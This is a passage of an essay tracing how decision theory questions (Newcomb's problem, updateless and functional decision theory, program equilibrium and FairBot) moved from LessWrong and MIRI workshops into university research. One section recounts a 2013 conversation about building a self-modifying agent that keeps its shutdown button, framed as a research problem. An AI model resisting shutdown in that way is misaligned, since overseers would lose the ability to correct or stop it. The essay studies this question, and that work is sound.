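# People, funding and institutions that carried decision theory questions into academic AI

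## Decision theory inside and outside universities around 2010

Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational, given what an agent believes and wants. It goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli. Philosophers, economists and statisticians built its modern forms in the twentieth century, mostly with human choosers in mind. From about 2009, a small group writing mainly on the internet forum LessWrong took up the narrower question of how an artificial agent should decide when others can predict it, copy it or read its code. The group published little in journals, and its most active members worked outside universities. Roughly a decade later, computer scientists at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were writing papers on the same question. Grants, new research centres and people who changed jobs account for part of that change, though the evidence is better for some of these than for others.

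### Newcomb's problem and three ways to answer it

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle behind most of this work, which he got from the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent stands in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one.

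Suppose the agent treats her choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Now suppose she reasons about what her choice can cause. It cannot change what is already in the boxes. If p is the probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

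According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects are best, so its followers take two. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. They can also grant that it would be rational, before the predictor arrives, to become disposed to take one box, and still hold that taking both is right once she has left.

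EDT also faces an awkward case, in which smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Refraining from smoking is evidence of not having the lesion, but does nothing to remove it. A simple evidential reasoner still gives up smoking, while a causal one smokes. Some refined versions of EDT recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) described CDT as the academic standard while arguing against it.

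The LessWrong writers wanted an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the smoking lesion problem. They proposed a family of logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional), in which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) explained the idea in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second displays, though neither affects the other. On this view, an accurate predictor is like the second calculator, because she has already computed the function that the agent is about to compute. The lesion computes nothing, so the agent has no reason to treat it the same way.

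### Why software raises the question

Programs are more likely than people to encounter a predictor who is right 99% of the time or a duplicate of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that software is routinely copied, so two people might well send near-copies of one agent to bargain with each other, and that some agents will run on open code. Anyone with a program's code and enough computing power can also simulate it, at least in principle.

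The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, played once. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so a causal reasoner defects. Two identical causal reasoners therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 2 by cooperating. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a version of Newcomb's problem. A decision is Newcomb-like if someone has already acted on a prediction of what the agent will choose, or if it has the same structure as such a decision. The twins need not be perfect copies. If the opponent makes the same move 90% of the time, an evidential reasoner values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting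 at 1.2.

Soares and Fallenstein base their case mainly on the difference between facing a dilemma and designing an agent that will face it. Someone already in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin can say that her choice will not affect the twin's, but a programmer writing an agent that will face its own copy is choosing for both players and should not write one that defects. This is close to what causal decision theorists concede about dispositions. Much of the dispute looks less urgent to a designer, though it remains, because the designer still has to specify how the agent will reason when it has to choose.

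Game theorists had a way of avoiding that last difficulty. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a program that could read the other players' programs, instead of choosing a move. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Such a stable outcome is called a program equilibrium. Because ordinary game theory applies to the people who submit the programs, Tennenholtz did not need a theory of how the programs themselves should reason.

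Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that players can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit him to if they combined against him. They all submit the same program, which plays its part in the outcome when all the texts match and punishes any player who submitted a different text. In the table above, the payoff a player can be limited to is 1, so mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

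The weakness of testing for identical text is that two programs that behave identically but are written differently will defect against each other. Having each program simulate the other does not help by itself, since neither can finish until the other does (Caspar Oesterheld later found a simple way round this). Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, found a solution using logic, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reproduced his proof from an unpublished draft. The paper's FairBot program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S itself. FairBot's rule makes this conditional provable for the statement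 "both cooperate", so a proof of that statement exists and both programs find it. As long as the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, and two versions written in different programming languages will still cooperate.

### Who was working on it, and where

LessWrong opened in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's earlier blog posts as its first content. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small donor-funded non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI later called its mathematical research on ideal reasoning and decision "agent foundations".

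Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle named counterfactual mugging on the forum on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, begun by Issa Rice. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. On 13 August, Wei Dai (2009) wrote the puzzle as a short computer program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with the agent starting with $100. If the prediction is perfect, an agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. One that refuses keeps $100 either way. An agent that revises its probabilities after learning that the coin landed heads sees only a loss of $100 from paying. Dai's agent therefore does not revise its probabilities before choosing, which is why the theory was later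 named updateless decision theory.

In February 2010, Dai revised the proposal so that the agent picks a rule f, which assigns an output to every possible input, and then follows it. McAllister (2011) formalized this in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, where the agent picks the f with the highest EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E). The sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is how much the agent values a history, and M(f,E) is the weight it gives that history if it adopts f. McAllister cites Dai's two forum posts.

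A forum author can post whenever they like and get criticism afterwards in the comments, whereas a peer-reviewed paper appears only after an editor has accepted it and specialists have read it, usually asking how it relates to earlier work. Dai wrote his post partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory soon, and one reader complained that people kept referring to a theory nobody could look up. Yudkowsky posted a summary six days after Dai's post, doubted that writing a book on the theory would be the best use of his time, and released a paper in 2010. Some commenters tested the theory as a referee might. One constructed a game in which a player choosing an AI to enter against timeless agents would earn 6 by submitting a causal agent and 5 by submitting a timeless one. Yudkowsky replied that the case fell outside the class of problems his original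 theory covered, but called it an interesting dilemma.

Some of the discussion took place on a closed mailing list named "decision-theory-workshop". In April 2010 Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) had anticipated parts of the theory, sent the list a problem about an agent with enough computing power to work out the prediction for itself. Slepnev posted the problem on LessWrong in May 2011. Dai proposed another version of his theory on the list in 2011, but no description of it appeared on LessWrong until 2013.

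Philosophers were also debating decision theory. Andy Egan had published counterexamples to CDT in 2007, and Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, proposed a theory that would handle them while staying as close to CDT as possible. Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) challenged a standard defense of decision rules that lead to disaster, which is that they do so only for agents who cannot bind themselves in advance. His manuscript is dated 20 May 2009, less than three months before Dai's post, and Timelines Wiki notes that Meacham's procedure resembles Dai's. Neither the dates nor the resemblance is evidence that either man knew of the other's work.

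A few scattered game theorists had studied players that can read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues trace this work back to Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s imagined players as machines that exchange code before a game, but still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described the program that cooperates with its exact copy. Tennenholtz arrived at it again in 2004, and Lance Fortnow extended the idea in 2009.

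### How much contact there was

Ideas moved easily from philosophy to the forum. Yudkowsky's summary refers readers to Judea Pearl on causation, James Joyce's book on CDT and Marion Ledwig's thesis on Newcomb's problem. Few ideas moved the other way. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory*, which gives an Oxford philosophy address, cites a LessWrong post on what is wrong with EDT. This is a sign of some contact, but from a single author.

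LessWrong seems to have had almost no contact with academic game theory. In 2012 a contributor posted *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, reporting that the forum's idea of cooperation between programs that recognise their own text was already in Tennenholtz, Fortnow and a new paper by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes. The contributor had searched for earlier work, and so had Patrick LaVictoire, a postdoctoral mathematician, at the contributor's request. Both missed it because they didn't have the right keywords. Fortnow's paper turned up by accident, probably during a search on decisions with limited computing time, and the contributor described having "a mini-crisis of faith" as a result. As far as the contributor knew, academics had not yet found the version based on Löb's theorem.

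This is good evidence that forum members rediscovered the copy-checking program. It is weaker evidence about the rest, since two failed searches with the wrong words could just as easily have missed other work. The gap in citations closed soon afterwards. Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire among them, open their 2014 paper with the academic history, and LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) presented a version at an academic workshop on multi-agent systems. By then, MIRI had begun holding its own research workshops.

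### What attendance, jobs, authorship and grants can show

Most of the later history comes from four kinds of record. One is the attendance list, which shows who was at the same meeting and when. It cannot show what they discussed or whether a participant already had the idea, and it omits people who only wrote to each other, such as the members of the closed mailing list.

Employment records show when a person joined an institution, which matters when an idea appears there soon after. But people don't always do their work at the institution they list. Tennenholtz's title page gives his address as the Technion in Haifa, though according to a footnote he did the work in Stanford's computer science department. A new employee may also have been hired for work unrelated to the idea.

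Co-authorship is firmer evidence, since every author has signed the same claims. But it does not show who contributed what, and it can omit the most important contributor. Slepnev proved the central theorem about FairBot, but the paper that made it known does not list him among its six authors. His part is on record because a footnote credits him, and such an acknowledgement is better evidence of where an idea came from than any list of authors.

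Grant records give a sum, a date, a recipient and usually a stated purpose. Several of the funders belong to, or grew out of, effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and some of them publish their reasons for making a grant. But money often goes to people who are already doing the work. If the only evidence is a grant one year and a paper the next, the department may have had the idea before anyone applied for the grant.

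## MIRI's research workshops, 2012 to 2018

The closed mailing list where Drescher and Dai posted their problems came out of a decision theory workshop that MIRI ran in March 2010. Dai, Drescher, Stuart Armstrong and a few others met Yudkowsky there, and about a dozen more people joined some of the discussions. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that much of the progress on timeless and updateless theories had since come from the list, mostly through people MIRI did not employ. The ones he named (Dai, Slepnev, Armstrong and Nesov) were all part of the LessWrong discussion already. In November 2012 MIRI began a series of workshops that also brought in mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers from universities.

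### How a workshop worked

The first workshop had four participants and lasted a week. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, brought an idea for how a formal system could reason about its own truth. Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently rich system of ordinary logic can define truth for its own sentences, and Christiano hoped to avoid this limit by letting the system assign probabilities to them. Yudkowsky recalled in MIRI's newsletter (MIRI, 2013) that the group proved one version after another could not work, until they found one that looked as if it might. The result had no direct bearing on Newcomb's problem, but the format seemed to work, and MIRI held five more workshops in 2013.

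Muehlhauser gave three aims for the workshops: to find people MIRI should hire, to show its problems to more researchers, and to make progress on those problems. The first aim conflicts with the other two if the goal is to establish a subject in universities, because a good recruit may leave a university to join MIRI.

Some participants were invited and others applied. Between June and December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications. By the time of the review, it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop. MIRI had had little or no earlier contact with about half of the 23. In May 2014, it also began paying for meetings organised by other people, under the name MIRIx. According to MIRI (2014), these could range from friends reading papers over snacks to multi-day research workshops. One purpose was to find people to hire or invite to the main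 workshops. MIRI has since ended the programme.

The 2013 workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials on "open problems", questions that MIRI had tried to state precisely enough for a newcomer to work on. Alex Altair, then a MIRI researcher, wrote up one such problem in decision theory in April 2013. Before that, newcomers had to learn about it from LessWrong posts or a 117-page report.

The workshops' written output varied widely. The December 2013 workshop led to seven short technical reports, several of which MIRI said built on work from July and November. Other workshops produced a blog post or two. The April 2013 workshop lasted three weeks, but only five of its twelve participants could stay throughout. MIRI then held workshops of about a week, and shortened them to three days or a weekend from 2015.

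Many participants attended more than one workshop. All nine people at the May 2014 workshop had been to an earlier one, as had all nine at a decision theory workshop in August 2016. Patrick LaVictoire, the mathematician who had searched for academic work on program equilibrium, attended 17 workshops, first while at the University of Wisconsin, then while at the company Quixey, and finally as a MIRI employee.

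### The numbers

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 workshops between November 2012 and July 2018. Decision theory was the stated focus of five: one in September 2013, three in 2015 and one in August 2016. Most of the others dealt with self-reference, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted) or, from 2016, the safety of machine learning systems. The last workshop brought together interns from MIRI and from Berkeley's new AI safety centre.

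The list names the participants at 23 of the workshops, for a total of 242 attendances, counting people once for each workshop they attended. In 102 of these (42%), the participant worked or studied at a university. The share was almost the same at the five decision theory workshops, at 22 of 51 (43%). These figures are probably a little low, because the list gives no affiliation for some people.

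The university share also fell, from 38 of 55 attendances in 2013 to 16 of 59 in 2016, partly because MIRI's own staff grew. Staff members account for 75 of the 242 attendances, and without them the university share over the whole period is 61%.

An attendee with a university affiliation could be anyone from a student to a full professor. In 2013, the one year for which MIRI published details, 35 different researchers attended the workshops. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three were assistant professors or higher. Muehlhauser wrote that almost all the participants were under 30 and had few publications, and that MIRI needed people with more experience.

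### Robust cooperation and the September 2013 workshop

The paper on programs that cooperate by proof came out of the April 2013 workshop. MIRI (2013) had planned to bring back the four people from the first workshop and add eight more, and the paper's six authors were all among these twelve. LaVictoire brought earlier work on the problem, which the group improved. The argument that two FairBots cooperate uses A for "the first FairBot cooperates", B for "the second FairBot cooperates", and □ for "there is a proof that". FairBot's rule gives A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem then gives A ∧ B. FairBot has a weakness. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this by also requiring a proof that its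 opponent would defect against a program that always defects. These results assume unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch (2016) removed that assumption in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

This is the best-documented result of the series, with a dated meeting, a list of attendees and a paper by half of them. Slepnev had already proved the central theorem before the workshop. The workshop gave several people who knew the right mathematics time together, and they turned a forum result into a general theory and a paper that academics could cite.

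Slepnev himself came to the next workshop on the subject, held from 7 to 13 September 2013. MIRI's announcement gave the focus as "the foundations of decision theory" and named eleven participants. Six had university affiliations: Christiano, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran from the University of Southern California, Cameron Freer from MIT, Ilya Shpitser from Southampton, Nisan Stiennon from Stanford, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who listed both MIT and Stanford. The other five were Dai and Drescher, who worked independently, Slepnev and LaVictoire, who worked in industry, and Yudkowsky. At the workshop, the people who had developed updateless decision theory on LessWrong worked alongside academics who studied causation, probability and logic.

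This workshop produced less than the April one. The group tried to think of well-posed problems, extended the work on robust cooperation, made some progress towards formalizing updateless decision theory, and devised new puzzles, including the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. MIRI lists the results as "still being written up in various forms" and names no paper.

### The October 2013 conversation about strategy

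Just over six weeks later, on 27 October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted parts of MIRI's plan. According to MIRI (2014), which published a summary that all five had approved, these were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt had been at the April workshop. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, runs to 62 pages. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell.)

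Muehlhauser said that one reason MIRI had turned from studying the long-term prospects of AI to mathematics was that its traction with academics was "much greater with technical research than strategic research". He gave no figures, and the comparison could be true even if few academics were interested in either. His own review of the year supports this reading. He wrote that the workshops had shown MIRI's problems to many new people but had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

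At the outset, Steinhardt disagreed that AI researchers saw self-reflection as an important problem, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and thought it might be possible to add safety to a system later in its development. Amodei agreed on the last point. He pointed out that people were already building perceptual systems whose inner workings they did not understand, and did not see why an AI that used such systems would have to be dangerous.

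Yudkowsky replied to Amodei that he would be fairly happy to use a perceptual system of that kind as one component. He was worried about a system that rewrites itself, because each rewrite could corrupt its goals. Steinhardt trusted statistical testing more than proof. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee to hold under the conditions of the test, but that a system much more intelligent than people would operate under different conditions.

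They also disagreed about how to interest academics. Amodei thought it was enough to explain a problem in plain English and say why it mattered, since academics know how to formalize things. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to do 50% to 80% of the work itself before it could hand a problem over. His example was the Löbian obstacle. Ideally, an AI that rewrites itself could prove that its successor's proofs can be trusted, but Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, prevents it from proving this in general about a successor with the same proof system. Yudkowsky valued this problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and did not claim that it was a major obstacle to building AI. The agreed summary puts Steinhardt on Amodei's side, but in the transcript Steinhardt says he would expect Yudkowsky's approach to attract more people, since it amounts to offering them an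 easy paper.

The group then tested the argument on a real example. Yudkowsky proposed the problem of designing an agent that can rewrite itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt at first took this as a question about programs and thought the solution was easy: run any algorithm inside a wrapper that halts it when a certain input arrives. Yudkowsky objected that this left out the agent. He wanted one that pursues a goal and still has no reason to stop a person from pressing the button. Steinhardt said he worried about the assumption that an AI would be a rational agent of that sort, and called the classical theory of rational choice "a bad framework for AI". Yudkowsky said his assumptions were mainstream. By the end Steinhardt accepted that the problem was real, but not that it was the right one to work on yet.

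This exchange is better evidence about MIRI's difficulty with academics than either side's general claims. Although Steinhardt knew MIRI's work and had spent time at one of its workshops, the two men took a long time to agree on what the question was. When he and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014, Steinhardt suggested that differences of culture and communication were perhaps a bigger problem for MIRI than the length of its arguments. In MIRI's (2014) paraphrase, he said he would start from the software errors that people already worry about in autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper that took this approach, but some people had not liked the framing.

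MIRI believed it was engaging with universities. Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT, and Muehlhauser said he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. Karnofsky complained that MIRI talked to whichever academics would listen when it should have been talking to AI researchers.

In his review, Muehlhauser conceded some of this. The most common complaint he heard from leading researchers was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without a lot of effort. He had also found earlier academic work on every open problem that Yudkowsky had described. The earlier work on logical decision theory was two papers by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, from 2003 and 2005. He concluded that MIRI could present many of its problems as ordinary questions in philosophy, logic or computer science, though he still thought people made more progress if they kept AI safety in mind.

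### The workshops of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops, each on one topic. Three were on logical decision theory, in May, June and August. Four MIRI researchers attended all three, and 19 outsiders took part across the three, 14 of them with university affiliations. The outsiders in June included Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, and the philosopher Preston Greene from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Those in August included the philosopher Ben Levinstein, then at Oxford.

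The problem of logical counterfactuals came up repeatedly. An agent that chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure has to ask what would happen if the procedure returned "take both boxes". If the procedure in fact returns "take one box", that supposition contradicts a mathematical truth, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The agent needs another way to reason about outputs that its procedure does not give, and nobody had a satisfactory one. Participants in August 2015 worked on an approach based on the length of proofs, and the problem was one of the main subjects of the decision theory workshop a year later.

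In its list, MIRI credits these workshops with posts rather than papers. Five of the 19 outsiders are also listed at a later workshop. Two of them, Scott Garrabrant from UCLA and Sam Eisenstat from Twitter, had joined MIRI by November 2017.

The 2016 colloquium series was aimed at a broader group of academics. From 27 May to 17 June, MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute hosted talks and weekend workshops at MIRI's office in Berkeley. Attendance was free, and MIRI paid for some people's travel. Of the 17 speakers whose talks are available as video or slides, 12 came from universities, including Stuart Russell from Berkeley, Bart Selman from Cornell and Tom Dietterich from Oregon State. They were much more senior than most of the people who came in 2013. But they came to talk about AI safety in general, and three of the four weeks were on transparency, on robustness and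 on how to specify what people want.

The last week was on agent models and multi-agent dilemmas. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* gives abstracts for that week's four talks. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, spoke about trading algorithms in financial markets. Stefano Albrecht, from the University of Texas at Austin, presented a method for an agent to check whether its model of another agent is wrong. Stuart Armstrong talked about AI systems designed to have little effect on the world. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, gave the only talk on programs that read each other's code. He started from Tennenholtz's 2004 paper, so any game theorist who knew the literature on program equilibrium would have recognised the work.

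A one-day workshop on the same theme followed on 17 June. MIRI listed twelve institutions for it but named no participants. Michigan is not among them, so Wellman probably didn't stay. Carnegie Mellon, which is listed, became home years later to a laboratory on cooperation among AI systems, but without a participant's name there is no reason to connect the laboratory to the workshop.

### Where the participants went

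The table lists twelve people who attended at least one workshop. Each date in the second column is for a workshop that person attended. Most of the later affiliations up to 2017 come from MIRI's lists for subsequent workshops.

| Participant | Affiliation when attending | Later affiliation | Later published on decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley (Nov 2012) | OpenAI (Nov 2017) | Yes |
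| Patrick LaVictoire | University of Wisconsin (Apr 2013) | MIRI (May 2015) | Yes |
| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol (Apr 2013) | MIRI (May 2015) | Yes |
| Andrew Critch | PhD, UC Berkeley (Apr 2013) | MIRI (June 2016), UC Berkeley (Nov 2017) | Yes |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford (Apr 2013) | UC Berkeley (from 2019) | None known |
| Kenny Easwaran | University of Southern California (Sept 2013) | Texas A&M (May 2015) | Yes |
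| Ilya Shpitser | University of Southampton (Sept 2013) | Johns Hopkins (from 2015) | None known |
| Cameron Freer | MIT (Sept 2013) | Gamalon and Borelian, companies (Aug 2016) | None known |
| Nisan Stiennon | Stanford (Sept 2013) | Google (Nov 2016) | None known |
| Preston Greene | Nanyang Technological University (June 2015) | Nanyang Technological University (2018) | Yes |
| Ben Levinstein | Oxford (Aug 2015) | University of Illinois (by 2020) | Yes |
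| Jelena Luketina | Aalto University (Aug 2015) | University of Montreal (Aug 2016) | None known |

This selection favours people who published on decision theory, and most of those who attended only one workshop are not known to have done so. Shpitser, for example, works on causal inference, which is close to what causal decision theory needs, and he spent a week with the people who had invented updateless decision theory, but he seems to have written nothing on decision theory afterwards. Steinhardt got a post in a university department where he could have taught the subject, but he had doubted the subject's value from the start.

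Of those who did publish, Christiano, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Critch worked for MIRI at some point or were associated with it, and Easwaran, Greene and Levinstein are philosophers. The MIRI group mostly moved out of universities. Fallenstein left Bristol for MIRI, and among people not in the table, Garrabrant came to MIRI from UCLA, Jessica Taylor from Stanford and Abram Demski from the University of Southern California. The main exception is Critch, who went from MIRI to Berkeley. The workshops clearly worked as a way of recruiting for MIRI, but there is much less evidence that they brought decision theory into computer science departments.

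### The philosophers

Philosophy departments already had people working on Newcomb's problem, so MIRI did not have to persuade them it was worth studying. In May 2015, MIRI helped organise and fund a conference on self-prediction at Cambridge with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price were the local organisers, and two philosophical charities, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, also contributed.

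The subject was agents whose confidence about what they will decide affects how they deliberate. For instance, someone who is nearly sure she will take both boxes has reason to think the opaque one is empty, and may want to take that into account while she is still deciding. The provisional programme in the University of Cambridge's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference* has 19 talks over six days, plus an introductory tutorial and a public lecture by Russell. Three speakers (Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Nate Soares) worked at MIRI, and four more (Armstrong, Easwaran, Slepnev and Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher of logic from Munich) had been to its workshops in 2013. Most of the rest were established academics, including James Joyce, whose book on causal decision theory Yudkowsky had recommended in 2009, and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist from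 Cornell.

The contact at this conference was closer than at most of the workshops, where the philosophers were being introduced to somebody else's research programme. Soares gave a talk called "What is a what if?", and Slepnev spoke on models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals. The audience included some leading defenders and critics of CDT. Neither speaker had an academic post, and the conference gave both a chance to get specialist criticism that LessWrong could not reliably provide. The conference programme doesn't record the replies.

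Easwaran's path is the easiest to follow. He attended MIRI's workshop in September 2013, spoke at Cambridge on "Towards a classification of Newcomb-style problems", and later published "A Classification of Newcomb Problems and Decision Theories" in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. He sorts the problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure linking the act to the prediction, and sorts the theories by where in that structure they treat the agent as intervening. Causal decision theory, for example, places the intervention at the act itself, while a theory concerned with dispositions places it further back. He can therefore describe logical decision theories and older philosophical ones in the same terms. This history doesn't show that MIRI gave him the idea, since he had published on decision theory before 2013 and may have been invited for that reason.

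Greene spoke at Cambridge on a difficulty for CDT and went to MIRI's second introductory workshop on logical decision theory four weeks later. His "Success-First Decision Theories" appeared in 2018 in Ahmed's edited collection on Newcomb's problem. In it, Greene argues that one should judge a decision theory by how well the people who follow it do. The LessWrong writers had relied on a similar argument, that one-boxers end up rich, which causal decision theorists reject. Again, Greene could have held this view before his contact with MIRI, since philosophers had been debating that argument for decades.

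Levinstein and Soares both attended the third introductory workshop on logical decision theory in August 2015, and in 2020 they published "Cheating Death in Damascus" in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. The title comes from an old puzzle. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted her choice and will be waiting in that city. If she is inclined to stay, she has reason to think that Death will be in Damascus, so under CDT she should flee. Once she is inclined to flee, she has reason to think he will be in Aleppo, so under CDT she should stay. Functional decision theory avoids this circle by recognising that Death's prediction depends on the same procedure she is using to decide. She cannot escape him by choosing either city, so she should stay if the journey costs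 anything. The paper uses this and other cases to argue that functional decision theory does better than both CDT and EDT.

The paper brought one of the logical decision theories into a major peer-reviewed philosophy journal, eleven years after Dai and Yudkowsky had set out their versions on LessWrong. Its first author was a philosopher, and neither author worked in a computer science department. There is no record of whether the collaboration began at the workshop, and MIRI lists a different project for that weekend.

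## Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and the Australian National University

Jan Leike, one of the outsiders at MIRI's June 2015 workshop on logical decision theory, was a doctoral student in computer science at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, whose theory of an ideal learning agent raised some of the questions MIRI was asking. In 2015 and 2016, Leike published two papers on related topics, one with Hutter and fellow student Tom Everitt on causal and evidential decision theory, and one with two MIRI researchers on agents that predict each other.

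### Hutter's ideal agent

Hutter's agent, AIXI, is an idealized case of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as it makes observations. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gives researchers a precise standard for what a perfect learner would do.

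AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, which it affects only through its actions. A real agent runs on a physical computer that other parts of the world can inspect, copy or damage. AIXI also considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so if two AIXI agents met, neither would include the other among the possibilities it considers. Hutter's students therefore had their own reasons to ask how an agent should model itself and others like it.

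### Contact with MIRI

MIRI lists Leike at two workshops. The first, in Oxford from 23 to 29 November 2013, dealt with reflective agents and with probabilities for logical statements. Leike was then at the University of Freiburg. He had moved to ANU by the second, the Berkeley workshop of 12 to 14 June 2015. Benya Fallenstein attended both workshops and later became his co-author.

Everitt is not on any of the lists that give names. The evidence of his contact with MIRI is an acknowledgement in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), where Everitt, Leike and Hutter write that their work started at a "MIRIxCanberra workshop" sponsored by MIRI. The acknowledgement does not list the attendees. MIRI began sponsoring MIRIx meetings in May 2014 and the paper came out in June 2015, so the workshop must have taken place between those dates. The three also thank Nate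 Soares of MIRI for feedback, and Mayank Daswani and Daniel Filan for early contributions. An Australian Research Council grant paid for part of the work.

ANU is also listed among the institutions at all four weekend workshops of MIRI's 2016 colloquium series, but the list includes no names, so it doesn't establish whether Everitt or Leike attended.

The acknowledgement is more useful than most attendance records because it connects a particular meeting to a particular paper. It also shows a cheap way to bring decision theory questions into academia, since MIRI sponsored a meeting in Canberra and the people who wrote the paper already had places in a university research group.

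### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

Everitt and colleagues wanted a decision theory for an agent that is part of its environment. In their model, the environment has a hidden state s, which the agent cannot observe but which may influence both its action a and its next observation e. For a single decision, EDT and CDT differ only in the probability they give to s:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

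CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s)

Both sums run over the possible hidden states. The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that something outside the system sets the action. The action then carries no information about its usual causes, so the probability of s does not change.

Most earlier work had dealt with single decisions. If an agent acts many times, an evidential reasoner has to settle how much of its own behaviour to count as evidence. Let h be the history so far, u(e) the utility of an observation and μ the agent's model of the environment, which includes beliefs about its own future actions. A policy π gives an action for every possible history. Everitt and colleagues define two values for taking action a and then following π:

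Action-evidential: V(ha) = Σ μ(e | ha) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

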